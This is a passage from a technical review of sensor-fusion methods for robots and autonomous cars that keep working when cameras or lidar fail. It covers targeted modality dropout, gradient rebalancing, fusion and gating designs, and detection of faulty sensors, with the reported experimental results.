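The direct test is *removal*, in which testers take the sensor away, run the policy and count the failures. The results can still mislead. An unfamiliar filler input can itself hurt performance, as the flat depth maps did in the tests of Rasool and colleagues, which makes reliance look greater than it is. The average features that Wu and colleagues insert reduce this problem, though an average may not resemble any real input. If two cameras show the same scene, removing either one may change nothing while removing both makes the policy fail, so testers have to try combinations as well. Testers also cannot tell from a success rate for the whole task when the policy needed the sensor.

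The ten-step substitutions of Lu and colleagues are more informative on that last question. The closed-gripper test of Li and colleagues also shows which sensor determines the action when two disagree, which removing a sensor cannot show. Both tests take many runs, so it makes sense to monitor gradients or attention during training and save the tests for the finished policy.

### Targeted Modality Dropout

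Shikada and colleagues use attention to decide what to remove. Their method, Targeted Modality Dropout, estimates the policy's dependence on each modality at every training step and removes the modality with the largest share. Their policy has three: camera images, the written instruction and the motor currents of both arms. The estimated dependence on modality m is

p(m) = Σ attention to the tokens of m / Σ attention to all tokens

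The attention weights are averages over all layers and heads of the part of the network that generates the actions, and both sums run over all its queries. The three shares add up to one. Each training step then works as follows:

1. In each training example, with probability ρ, set to zero all tokens of the modality that had the largest share at the previous step.
2. Run the network and compute the new shares from its attention.
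3. Update the network to reduce the imitation loss minus λH, where H = −Σ p(m) log p(m) and λ = 0.001.
4. Make the modality with the largest share the target for the next step.

The target comes from the previous step because the shares are known only after the network has run.

H is the entropy of the shares. It reaches its maximum of log 3, about 1.10, when the three shares are equal, and falls to about 0.23 if vision has 95% and the other two sensors split the rest equally. Subtracting H from the loss therefore rewards balanced attention.

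The removal probability ρ starts at zero, reaches 0.6 after 60,000 of the 300,000 training steps, and falls back to zero over the last 60,000, so that training ends with complete inputs. While dropout was active, vision was the target in 51% of steps, motor currents in 45% and the instruction in 5%. At the peak rate, this removes vision from roughly 31% of the examples, motor currents from 27% and the instruction from 3%.

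The entropy term seems to be responsible for much of the balance in attention. Before dropout, Shikada and colleagues measured attention shares of 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for motor currents. Vision fell to 0.19 during dropout, but all three shares had returned to their earlier values by the end of training. These final shares are weak evidence of what the policy needs, because the loss directly rewards balanced attention. A network could spread its attention evenly while its actions still depended mostly on the images. An adapter also mixes image and language tokens before the network measures attention, so those two shares do not describe separate inputs. Evidence that the method works therefore has to come from trials with the cameras off.

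### The test on a two-armed robot

Shikada and colleagues compared three policies on a real robot: one with ordinary training, one with the targeted method, and a control that chose the modality to remove at random and had no entropy term. Camera loss again means blanking all three cameras for a random 10% of movement batches. Each table entry is the number of successes in five trials.

| Task | Ordinary, all sensors | Ordinary, camera loss | Targeted, all sensors | Targeted, camera loss | Random, all sensors |
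| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

With 15 successes against 2, the targeted policy was clearly better under brief camera loss. It also had 15 successes with the cameras working, but the results differed by task. Under camera loss, it had one fewer success each on the towel and the paper and two more on the plug. The gain on the plug is probably chance, since losing the cameras is unlikely to help with that task, so the equal totals do not show that camera loss had no effect.

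The robot also moved more smoothly with the targeted policy. When a batch of movements computed without images reached the motors, the commands jumped by an average of 0.022 (in arbitrary units) with the targeted policy and 0.039 with the ordinary one. For batches computed with images, the average jumps were 0.010 and 0.012.

The comparison with random removal is much harder to interpret. The control lacked both the entropy term and the targeting, so either could account for the difference between 4 and 15 successes. It also removed each modality equally often, so at the peak rate 20% of its examples lacked the written instruction, compared with about 3% for the targeted method. Testing two more policies, one with random removal and the entropy term and one with the entropy term but no removal, would help separate these explanations. The researchers did not test the control with the cameras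 off, so its resistance to camera loss is unknown. Its poor result shows that removing inputs can ruin a policy's normal performance, but not that random dropout fails in general, since it has worked well on other robots.

The camera test favours the targeted policy because it removes images by zeroing their tokens, exactly as in that policy's training, whereas the ordinary policy had never received zeroed tokens. Some of the ordinary policy's failures may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. The losses were also short, because each batch was affected independently and any two consecutive batches had only a 1% chance of both being lost. Shikada and colleagues did not test lasting camera loss or frozen images, although frozen images hurt other robot policies more than black ones did.

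### A possible cost to precise grasping

The targeted policy never closed the zipper. With all sensors working, it failed to grasp the pull tab in all five trials, while the ordinary policy succeeded in three, twice after repeated attempts. Given three successes in total, two equally good policies would have a result this favorable to the ordinary policy about 8% of the time, so the difference could be bad luck. The targeted policy also failed all five trials under camera loss, which makes bad luck less likely. In two of the towel trials, it grasped only one end.

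Shikada and colleagues suggest that reducing the dependence on vision may have made precise grasping harder, but their data cannot establish this. It is plausible because motor currents show when the gripper touches the tab but not where the tab is beforehand. There is no particular reason to give every modality equal attention in a task like this. *SLA* avoids part of the problem by dropping only the robot's joint readings, never the images, but it is designed to strengthen vision, not to work without it.

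*Factorizing Diffusion Policies for Observation Modality Prioritization* (2025) goes further and deliberately prioritizes some modalities over others. It notes that repetitive motions such as sweeping depend more on the robot's own posture, while locating an object depends strongly on vision. A sensible goal for a policy that has to survive camera loss would be to use images fully whenever they are available and still be able to hold an object or retreat safely without them. Engineers should test a balanced policy's most delicate grasp separately before deploying it.

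### Slowing down the dominant modality

Instead of removing the dominant modality, training can make the network learn from it more slowly. Wei and colleagues first estimate how well each modality predicts the correct answer on its own. If r is the ratio between the stronger modality's score and the weaker one's, they multiply the gradient of the stronger modality's encoder by

k = 1 − α tanh(r − 1)

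and leave the other encoder's gradient unchanged. With α = 0.5 and a modality that scores twice as high as the other, k is about 0.62. They also add random noise to the gradients, because smaller gradients can make a network generalise less well. A companion method uses the same ratio to set the probability of dropping the stronger modality, and so anticipates Targeted Modality Dropout with a measure other than attention.

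In emotion recognition from faces and voices, adjusting the gradients raised accuracy from 66.9% to 74.6%, and dropping the stronger modality raised it to 75.1%. On a much larger dataset of everyday sounds and videos, the gains were only about one percentage point.

Lu and colleagues adapt gradient rebalancing to robots. Their policy outputs continuous movements, so there is no correct class to score. Instead, they use the gripper's path to estimate the probability ρ that the arm is about to change its motion, and multiply the gradient for proprioception by a factor proportional to 1 − ρ. This makes the network learn less from proprioception when it should be using vision to locate the object.

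| Training method | Average success, eight simulated tasks | Successes on real robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras only | 72.6% | 76/120 |
| Cameras and gripper pose | 62.8% | 52/120 |
| Same, with the pose randomly masked | 73.3% | 70/120 |
| Same, with adjusted gradients | 80.7% | 99/120 |

Random masking recovered most of the performance lost by including the pose, and on one simulated task it outperformed gradient adjustment, 79.2% to 73.6%. But overall, only gradient adjustment made including the pose clearly beneficial, probably because masking at a fixed rate also withholds the pose during steady movements, when it is useful.

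All these results come from tests with every sensor working. Gradient rebalancing can improve a neglected sensor's encoder, but the network never trains with an input missing, so the filler values used for a lost sensor are as far from its training data as before. Rebalancing may complement sensor dropout but cannot replace it.

### Blurring the images early in training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTR*, reduce the quality of the dominant input instead. Their robot arms have cameras and measure the external forces on their joints. These forces stay near zero until the arm touches something, so an ordinary policy tends to ignore them. (Joint positions, by contrast, are informative all the time, which may be why proprioception dominates in some studies and vision in others.)

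FACTR blurs the images heavily at the start of training and gradually sharpens them. Under a strong blur, all images look nearly the same to the network, so it can tell situations apart only by the force readings. By the time the details appear, the network has already learned to use those readings.

The researchers trained policies on 50 demonstrations and tested them on four tasks, including lifting a box with two arms and rolling dough. With objects that had not appeared in training, success averaged 21.3% with cameras only, 61.2% with force added and 87.5% with force and the blurring schedule. Most of the improvement came from adding the force readings. In another test, the researchers knocked a lifted box out of the robot's grip. With unfamiliar boxes, the camera-only policy picked the box up again in 4 of 30 trials, the policy with force added in 16, and the policy with force and the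 blurring schedule in 27, which suggests that the last policy had learned to respond to the loss of contact.

Sharpening the images during training seems to help, though the evidence is weaker. On one task, policies trained with a constant level of blurring or downsampling succeeded in 15 to 17 of 25 trials, compared with 17 to 21 for policies trained with a decreasing level.

Liu, Li and colleagues did not test camera failure. Blurring the images early in training gives the policy some practice at acting on force alone, but training ends with sharp images, so the policy may lose that ability. A robot that must keep holding a box when its camera fails would still need training episodes in which the images disappear after it grasps the box.

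## Choosing a fusion network that works with inputs missing

Sensor dropout and rebalancing work with almost any network, but the design of the fusion step determines what the later layers receive when a sensor is missing. They may receive a block of zeros or the other sensor's features at full strength. Most of the evidence comes from 3D object detection, in which a car's network has to find the vehicles, pedestrians and other objects around it and draw a box around each.

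### Bird's-eye-view features

Pixels in a camera image and points in a lidar scan have different coordinates, so a network cannot add them directly. Many detectors first convert both into *bird's-eye-view features*, a top-down grid centred on the car with a list of numbers for each cell. Each position in the list is called a channel. *MambaFusion* uses 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, with 256 channels.

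Lidar points already have 3D positions, so sorting them into grid cells is easy, but an image does not give distances. Some detectors estimate how likely each distance is for each pixel and spread the pixel's features along its line of sight accordingly. Others start from the grid, compute where points at several heights above a cell would appear in the images, and collect the features found there. *UniBEV*, by Wang, Caesar and colleagues, uses this second method for the cameras and an almost identical one for the lidar, so that the two sets of features are alike enough to stand in for each other.

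### Following a zeroed lidar through the network

Let F_L and F_C be the lidar and camera features of one cell. *Concatenation* joins the two lists end to end, and the next layer multiplies the joined list by learned weights:

fused = W_L F_L + W_C F_C

If the lidar features are zero, only W_C F_C remains. The weights don't change, so a network that relied mostly on lidar now passes on a very weak signal.

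*Weighted averaging* uses two weights per channel that add up to one:

fused = A_L ⊙ F_L + A_C ⊙ F_C, with A_L + A_C = 1

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. A plain average sets both weights to 0.5. UniBEV learns one number per channel for each sensor, a_L for the lidar and a_C for the camera, and computes A_C = exp(a_C) / (exp(a_L) + exp(a_C)). When the lidar is missing, the software leaves its term out of both the weighted sum and the denominator. A_C becomes exp(a_C) / exp(a_C) = 1, so the later layers receive the camera features unscaled.

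*Gating* computes new weights for every input:

fused = W_L (G_L ⊙ F_L) + W_C (G_C ⊙ F_C)

Here a small extra network calculates the gates G_L and G_C, which lie between 0 and 1, from the features of both sensors. Each gate multiplies its sensor's features, so it can't restore lidar features that have been zeroed. The network can only compensate by letting more of the camera's features through.

Suppose one channel indicates a vehicle, and the detector reports a vehicle when the channel's fused value exceeds 2.5. The lidar feature is 4 and the camera feature is 3. Every design except the plain average weights lidar by 0.8 and camera by 0.2. In the gated designs, the gates supply these weights and the layer weights are 1.

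| Fusion | Both working | Lidar lost, announced | Lidar zeroed, silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concatenation | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Normalised weights | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Gate that raises the camera to 0.9 without lidar | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Gate that leaves the camera at 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaging protects the detector only if the software receives a signal that the lidar is out and can exclude it. Without that signal, the average includes the lidar's zeros and the detector misses the vehicle. A gate doesn't need the signal, because it works from the features themselves, but it must have learned to respond correctly when an input is missing.

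Sensor dropout can raise the camera weight in the concatenation design. But, as with the two-sensor car, weights large enough for one sensor alone are too large when both are working. Later layers can partly correct for this because they are nonlinear.

### Leaving out a sensor's tokens

Transformers offer another way to avoid placeholders. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Modal Transformer*, describe CMT, a detector that converts images and lidar features into tokens and adds an encoding of each token's 3D position. A set of *object queries*, lists of numbers that each stand for one possible object, then collect information from the tokens by attention:

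output = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q is the query vector, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value that the network computes from token i. Both sums run over the tokens that are present. Without lidar tokens, the camera tokens' weights grow so that they still add up to one, as in UniBEV. Zero-filling would work less well, because a token with a key and value of zero still adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, so it takes weight from the camera tokens and contributes nothing.

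Some designs cannot run without a particular sensor. TransFusion, an earlier detector, picks its candidate objects from the lidar features before it uses the images. Without lidar it has no candidates, so training cannot make it work from images alone.

### Detection scores with one sensor missing

Most of these detectors use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a lidar and five radars. The usual measure, *mean average precision* (mAP), is high if a detector finds most of the real objects in each of ten classes and reports few false ones. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also counts errors in an object's position, size, orientation and speed.

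Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, modify BEVFusion, a widely used detector that concatenates bird's-eye-view features. They average the lidar and camera features instead when both sensors work, and pass on the remaining sensor's features unchanged when one is missing. All later layers form a *shared branch* that processes fused, lidar-only and camera-only features with the same weights. They train the network on every example in all three forms, whereas the sensor dropout used for CMT and UniBEV left half the examples complete and removed lidar from one quarter and the camera from another.

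The table gives mAP in percent on the nuScenes validation drives.

| Detector and training | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMT, complete inputs | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| CMT, sensor dropout | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| CMT, separate single-sensor networks | – | 62.4 | 40.6 |
| UniBEV, sensor dropout | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| UniBEV, separate single-sensor networks | – | 57.8 | 36.9 |
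| BEVFusion, as trained by Essl and colleagues | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion, all three forms | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

Leaving out a missing sensor's tokens avoids misleading zeros, but the network still has to learn to locate objects from images alone. CMT leaves the tokens out, yet it detected nothing without lidar until its training included masked inputs. (The CMT paper's text states that losing the cameras does more harm than losing the lidar, but its table shows the opposite.) UniBEV behaved similarly, scoring 3.0 on cameras alone when Wang and colleagues removed cameras in training but never the lidar. In the opposite case, with no lidar-only training examples, it still scored 45.5 on lidar alone, probably because the network relies on lidar enough in ordinary training to learn good features for it.

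By comparison, the fusion operation made little difference. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of UniBEV with the same dropout, and their camera-only scores were 34.4 with concatenation, 35.1 with a plain average and 35.0 with learned weights. The concatenating version had half as many channels per sensor, to keep the joined list the same length, so even this small gap may not come from the zeros. BEVFusion, which also concatenates, scored 22.6 in their experiments. It converts images to the grid by estimating distances and differs in other ways, so how the camera features are built probably matters more than how the network combines them.

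SB-BEVFusion did very well with lidar alone but poorly with cameras alone. Essl and colleagues suggest that UniBEV does better with cameras because of how it collects image features. Another possible reason is that they froze SB-BEVFusion's sensor encoders and trained only the later layers, for three epochs. The camera encoder had been trained for use alongside lidar, and freezing it kept it from adapting to use on its own.

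The single-sensor networks can be used to estimate how much a better fusion design could still gain. With dropout, CMT came within 2.3 points of its own camera-only network and UniBEV within 1.9. Most of the fall from 70 to 38 therefore reflects what this type of network can get out of camera images. A better fusion step is unlikely to recover much of it, but better use of the images might. *MambaFusion* scores 74.9 with both sensors and keeps 67.3% of that without lidar, or about 50, and 85.2% without cameras, or about 64. It processes eight frames at a time, and when lidar is missing, earlier frames may supply some of the depth that a single image lacks. The shares mentioned earlier, 79.7% without lidar and 87.9% without cameras, refer to the broader NDS.

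Losing a single camera is much less serious. CMT's NDS fell by 0.7 points on average when one of its six cameras was missing, and by 1.1 points when the front camera was missing.

Comparisons between papers can be off by more than any of these differences. Yan and colleagues retrained BEVFusion with dropout and got a camera-only score of 32, while Zhang and colleagues retrained the same version with the same dropout shares and got 12.1. Zhang and colleagues' version also fell from 66.9 to 56.1 with both sensors working. Dropout slightly improved CMT's score with complete inputs, so this fall suggests a problem with that training run, and any new design looks better when compared with the weaker baseline.

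### Why a corrupted sensor can be worse than none

A corrupted sensor can do more harm than a missing one because it can also spoil the information from the other sensors. Suppose a network averages a camera's and a lidar's estimates of the distance to a car ahead, and their errors are independent, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the average is 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5, better than either sensor alone. If dirt on the lidar raises its variance to 9, the variance of the average rises to 0.25 × (1 + 9) = 2.5, and using the camera alone would be better, with a variance of 1. With equal fixed weights, fusion is worse than the healthy sensor alone once the other sensor's variance is more than three times as large.

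Trained detectors show the same effect. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the lidar's field of view to a forward sector and left all cameras working. Seven conventional fused detectors then scored between 20.1 and 23.8 mAP. DETR3D, an older detector that uses only cameras, scores 34.3, so a car with one of the newer systems would have detected more objects by switching to the older one. Their simulated snow, which corrupts images and lidar together, produced a similar reversal. With both sensors intact, the fused detectors were at least ten points ahead of CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector. At the second-highest snow level, CenterPoint scored 11.9 and the conventional fused detectors 6.4 to 7.6. (None of them would be of much use at that level.)

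Fused detectors held up better in simulated darkness, which affects only the images. At the worst level, they stayed at 60 or above, ahead of CenterPoint's 56.3, while DETR3D fell to 2.0. Networks that rely mostly on lidar can tolerate bad images more easily than bad lidar.

*UP-Fuse* (2026) performs *panoptic segmentation*, which labels every lidar point with a class and separates individual objects. On clean nuScenes data it scored 80.7% with lidar and cameras, and 74.9% in a version without cameras. The cameras therefore add 5.8 points, so a camera fault that lowers the score by more than roughly that amount leaves the system worse off than having no cameras. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) reports that earlier systems lost 5 to 16 points to sensor failures and miscalibration, so many of those faults exceeded that threshold. UP-Fuse, which estimates how uncertain the image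 features are and gives unreliable ones less weight, lost only 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for an earlier system. These figures come from the method's own developer and depend on how severe the simulated failures were.

### When a gate helps

In the distance example, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances. With variances of 1 and 9, the camera gets 0.9 and the lidar 0.1, and the combined variance is 0.9, slightly better than the camera alone. Inverse-variance weighting can never do worse than the best sensor, provided the errors are independent and the variances are right. *MambaFusion* combines this rule with a gate g. In each grid cell, it computes

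fused = (g F_C / σ_C² + (1 − g) F_L / σ_L²) / (g / σ_C² + (1 − g) / σ_L²)

This formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network predicts both variances, σ_C² and σ_L², and computes the gate from information such as lidar point density and distance from the car.

Suppose g is 0.5, the camera feature is 3 with a variance of 1, and the lidar feature is zeroed. If the network also predicts a lidar variance of 1, the fused value is 1.5, half the camera feature's value. If it predicts 9, the fused value is 2.7. The network therefore has to learn to predict a high variance for an empty scan if it is to keep most of the camera signal. The training loss penalises variances far from 1 and otherwise adjusts them only through the detection results, so they may not match the sensors' real errors. In the actual network, the camera and lidar features also exchange information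 before this step, so a missing lidar's features would not be exactly zero.

Zhang and colleagues put a gate and a second camera path into a design called Grace-BEV. One path uses lidar measurements to place image features on the grid, and the other uses only the images. A first gate, TrustGate, mixes the two:

camera features = α × (path with lidar) + (1 − α) × (path without lidar)

The first gate computes α from the average and the maximum of the lidar features. A second gate, the FailSafe Fusion Block, then applies the gating equation. It computes a gate value for each channel and cell and multiplies the joined camera and lidar features by these values. All gate values start near 0.5, so neither sensor has an advantage when training begins.

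Without lidar, the version with neither gate nor the second path scored 12.1 mAP. Adding only the FailSafe block raised this to 15.5, adding only TrustGate and its paths raised it to 28.5, and the full design scored 32.8. Most of the gain therefore came from having a camera path that never needed lidar. With that path in place, Zhang and colleagues compared five fusion methods, and the FailSafe block beat plain concatenation by 4.3 points without lidar and 7.6 without cameras. The whole addition took 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

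A camera-only detector, trained as the first stage of the design, scored 32.6 on its own. Switching to such a detector whenever the lidar fails would therefore have done about as well as the gating. The gates are more useful for partial faults. With the narrowed lidar, Grace-BEV scored 41.1 to 42.8, depending on the detector it was built into, well above both the conventional fused detectors and the camera-only one.

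How TrustGate achieves its result is less clear. Its average α fell from 0.81 with complete inputs to 0.49 without lidar, but fixing α at 0.5 gave only 24.1 mAP without lidar, compared with 32.8 for the learned gate. These results are hard to reconcile, because an empty scan should give the gate the same input in every frame, and so an α of about 0.49 each time.

### When a gate has not been trained for the fault

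Zhang and colleagues also varied how often training removed each sensor. Half of the examples were always complete, and the scores are again mAP.

| Examples without lidar | Examples without cameras | Score, both working | Score, no lidar | Score, no cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
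| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The gate that never trained with lidar missing was almost useless when lidar was missing, even though it had a working camera path and had trained often with the camera missing. With both sensors working, all five versions scored within 0.8 points of each other, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Gates can also miss faults that leave their inputs looking normal. A frozen lidar scan has the same average and maximum features as the live scan it copies, so TrustGate would give it the same α. A network could detect the fault only by comparing the scan with earlier ones or with the cameras. Engineers who choose a gated design should train and test it on every fault in the loss specification, including frozen data, because a gate that handles blackouts may not handle the other faults.

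Gated networks also take more care to train. When Zhang and colleagues trained their whole network together from the start, it scored 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar. Training the camera path first, then the gates, then the whole network produced the much better results above.

### Choosing a path for each object

The most reliable sensor can differ between objects in the same scene. A distant pedestrian may return only a few lidar points but be recognisable in the image, while lidar can measure the position of a nearby car precisely. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) therefore uses a detector with three branches, one for the cameras, one for the lidar and one for both together. For each object query, a *router* computes a probability for each branch from the features around the object's estimated position and a summary of the whole scene, then selects the branch with the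 highest probability. Losing the lidar has no direct effect on objects that the router sends to the camera branch, because that branch does not use lidar.

Zhao and colleagues artificially degrade or remove sensors during training and train the router to choose the correct branch. When lidar failed, the router sent most queries to the camera branch, and in bad weather it still sent many to the fusion branch. They do not report detection scores for a complete sensor loss, so it is unknown how well the chosen branches perform in that case.

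On clean data, the full design scored 71.1 mAP, barely above the 70.7 of a single fusion branch, while three branches without a router scored only 52.4. In simulated fog, SARFusion scored 69.2, against 61.4 for the best competitor in its comparison. Its lead in snow was smaller, 64.8 to 63.5, and the comparison omits RoboFusion, a detector that scored 67.1 in what appears to be the same snow test, according to *MambaFusion*. Routing seems promising for fog, but these results do not establish it as the best design for bad weather in general.

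A simpler alternative is to train a separate network for each set of working sensors and switch between them. Hu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *t-READi*, argue against this because loading a network from disk when conditions changed slowed inference by up to 40%, and each network took up about 160 megabytes. A car that has to handle only a few announced sensor losses could keep all its networks in memory, which would take several hundred megabytes. Separate networks become impractical when there are many combinations of sensors, and they don't help when a sensor is only partly degraded. They are still a useful baseline, because a complicated fusion network is hard to justify if it performs worse without lidar than a plain camera-only network.

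### From detection to action

Detection scores do not measure how well a system drives or manipulates objects. A detector's mAP depends on its errors over thousands of recorded objects, and a parked car far to the side can count as much as a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. The tests are open-loop, so a missed object never leads to late braking or a collision. *MambaFusion* describes its remaining accuracy after a sensor failure as preserving "essential safety margins", but supporting that claim requires testing how the car drives. A few fusion designs have closed-loop results, including variance-guided fusion for cars and the Robust Multimodal Encoder for robots.

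Another approach combines actions instead of features. It trains a separate policy for each sensor, and each policy outputs a probability distribution over possible movements. Multiplying the distributions favours movements that all the policies consider likely:

p(action) ∝ p₁(action)^w₁ × p₂(action)^w₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. The camera policy gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each, and the lidar policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging the steering commands instead could send the robot into the obstacle. If the camera fails and the software is notified, it sets the camera policy's weight to zero, and the lidar policy continues as it was trained, with no placeholder for the camera input.

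Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Composable Diffusion Policy via Inference-Time Distribution-level Composition*, applied this to *diffusion policies*, which start from a random movement and refine it over many steps by removing estimated noise. Each noise estimate points away from the movements that the policy considers more likely, so subtracting it brings the result closer to them. Multiplying the distributions corresponds, approximately, to adding the noise estimates:

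combined estimate = w₁ × estimate from images + w₂ × estimate from 3D points

They combined two existing policies without further training and tested them on simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Images alone | 3D points alone | Equal weights | Best weights tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place an empty cup | 42% | 62% | 84% | 86% |
| Place a shoe | 37% | 36% | 60% | 60% |
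| Pick an apple from clutter | 5% | 26% | 13% | 25% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0% | 76% | 12% | 61% |

Combining two reasonably good policies worked much better than using either alone, but a useless policy ruined the performance of the one it was combined with. On the hammer task, giving the image policy a weight of even 0.1 reduced success from 76% to 61%. The cameras worked throughout, so this did not test sensor failure, but a policy that receives frozen images without warning could reduce success in the same way. The figures for the best weights are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those weights from nine settings after seeing the results for each task.

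Training a separate policy for each sensor can preserve information from sensors that matter only briefly. *New computational approach enhances multi-modal manipulation* (Bushman, 2026) describes a University of Illinois system that does this and multiplies the policies' distributions. A robot picking up a tool may depend on vision 95% of the time and on touch the other 5%, and a network that concatenates both inputs can treat touch as noise. A policy trained only on touch avoids this problem because it has no other input to rely on. Bushman reports that the system worked well with corrupted sensors but gives no success rates.

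Separate policies cannot learn from combinations of readings, for example that a certain force is safe only when the image shows a metal tool, not a glass one. They do make an announced sensor loss easier to test. Once the failed sensor's weight is zero, the remaining policy alone controls the robot, so engineers can run that policy by itself beforehand. They should start some of those runs mid-task, because the remaining policy may have to take over in a position it would never have reached on its own.

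## Detecting a lost sensor and responding while the system runs

A policy can set a lost camera's weight to zero only after the software has detected the loss. The software then has to judge whether the remaining data are good enough to act on. If they are, the machine can continue with fewer sensors or act on an estimate of the missing input. If not, it has to slow down or stop. The machine keeps moving while the software detects the loss and decides how to respond.

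### The cost of a late alarm

A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 15 m in half a second. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed on motorway-like roads without driver input. It sets the minimum distance at which the sensors must reliably recognise an object ahead, assuming that the car can brake at 5 m/s². Interpolating between the regulation's values gives 106 m at 30 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 m, which leaves 16 m for everything that happens before the car begins to slow down.

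Suppose a car's forward sensors all fail just as it comes within 106 m of a stationary vehicle, and the car brakes as soon as its software detects the failure.

| Detection delay | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 93 m | Stops 13 m short |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 105 m | Stops 1 m short |
| 1 s | 30 m | 120 m | Hits the vehicle at 43 km/h |
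| 2 s | 60 m | 150 m | Hits the vehicle at 76 km/h |

Real brakes take time to respond, so even half a second is probably too long here. Losing one of several sensors is less serious, because the others may still detect the vehicle.

### Missing, frozen and plausible data

A stream that stops is easy to detect. A camera that sends ten frames a second should deliver one every 0.1 s, and a timer can raise an alarm when none arrives. A shorter timeout detects a failure sooner but causes more false alarms. If 1% of frames go missing independently in normal operation, an alarm at every missing frame would go off about once every ten seconds. An alarm after three missing frames in a row would go off by mistake only about once in 28 hours, but if the camera did fail, a car at 30 m/s would travel 9 m from where it received its last image before the alarm went off.

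The timer does not detect a frozen camera if the software keeps delivering the old frame on schedule. A frame counter inside the camera can reveal the repetition. Comparing the pixels of successive images can also reveal it, because electronic noise makes identical images very unlikely from a working camera.

Data that are fresh and plausible but wrong are much harder to detect. A camera knocked out of alignment still delivers sharp, changing images. The software can compare them with data from another sensor, but a disagreement only shows that at least one of the two is wrong, not which one. With three sensors that measure the same thing, the software can go with the majority, provided the sensors don't fail together. In fog, for example, two cameras may both show an empty road because the car ahead is hidden.

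### Reconstructing each sensor from all of them

The Crossmodal Compensation Model in *Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) is an early example of a learned robot system that both identifies a faulty sensor and works around it. It receives colour images, depth images, wrist forces, and the gripper's position and speed. Each sensor's encoder estimates the same 128 features, with a variance for each. The model combines the estimates by inverse-variance weighting, so it can leave out a sensor by dropping that sensor's term.

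The network learns to reconstruct every input from the shared features and to predict things that matter for control, such as whether the gripper will be touching something at the next step. Each training step also drops the colour image, the depth image or the forces, and the network learns to keep the shared features close to those it computes from complete inputs.

While the robot runs, the model works as follows:

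1. Compute the shared features from all sensors and reconstruct each input from them.
2. Measure the difference between each input and its reconstruction, and compare it with a threshold for that sensor.
3. If several sensors exceed their thresholds, select the one whose error is the most standard deviations above its average in training.
4. Drop that sensor, recompute the shared features from the others and pass them to the policy.

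Step 3 is necessary because a corrupted image also changes the shared features, and can therefore spoil the reconstruction of the forces.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to insert a square peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. They trained three policies and ran each one 50 times per condition. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted input has a larger reconstruction error than a randomly chosen intact one.

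| Corrupted input | Detection score | Success if the policy uses the corrupted input | Success if the model drops it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 96.7% | – |
| Colour image | 0.98 | 29.3% | 80.7% |
| Depth image | 1.00 | 0.7% | 82.0% |
| Forces | 0.97 | 81.3% | 78.0% |

Dropping corrupted force readings did not help, and the researchers suspect the policy mostly ignored them. Force data was still useful as a backup for depth. A policy trained and run without it succeeded only 44.7% of the time after a corrupted depth image was dropped.

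Detecting a corrupted sensor and dropping it helps little, and can make performance worse, if the policy has not trained with sensors missing. One version of the model had not learned to keep its shared features stable when a sensor was missing. It detected corrupted images almost as well, with a score of 0.95, but the robot succeeded in 0.7% of trials after the model dropped them. Another model, with a score of 0.97, succeeded in 50.0% of trials when it used the corrupted images and in 8.7% when it dropped them.

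The test leaves out some hard cases, including corruption of more than one sensor at a time, errors in the gripper's position, and frozen images. The researchers also used corrupted examples to set the thresholds, which would be difficult for unforeseen faults. A detection score close to 1 can still mean frequent false alarms when the check runs many times a second. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less here than with a timer, because an unusual scene can cause false alarms for many frames.

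### Detecting a fault by surprise

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* uses the recent past as an additional reference. A world model predicts the next state before any new reading arrives and then updates that prediction with the reading. *Surprise* is the size of the update, which the researchers measure as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the updated distribution and the predicted one. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², it equals

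surprise = (updated mean − predicted mean)² / (2σ²)

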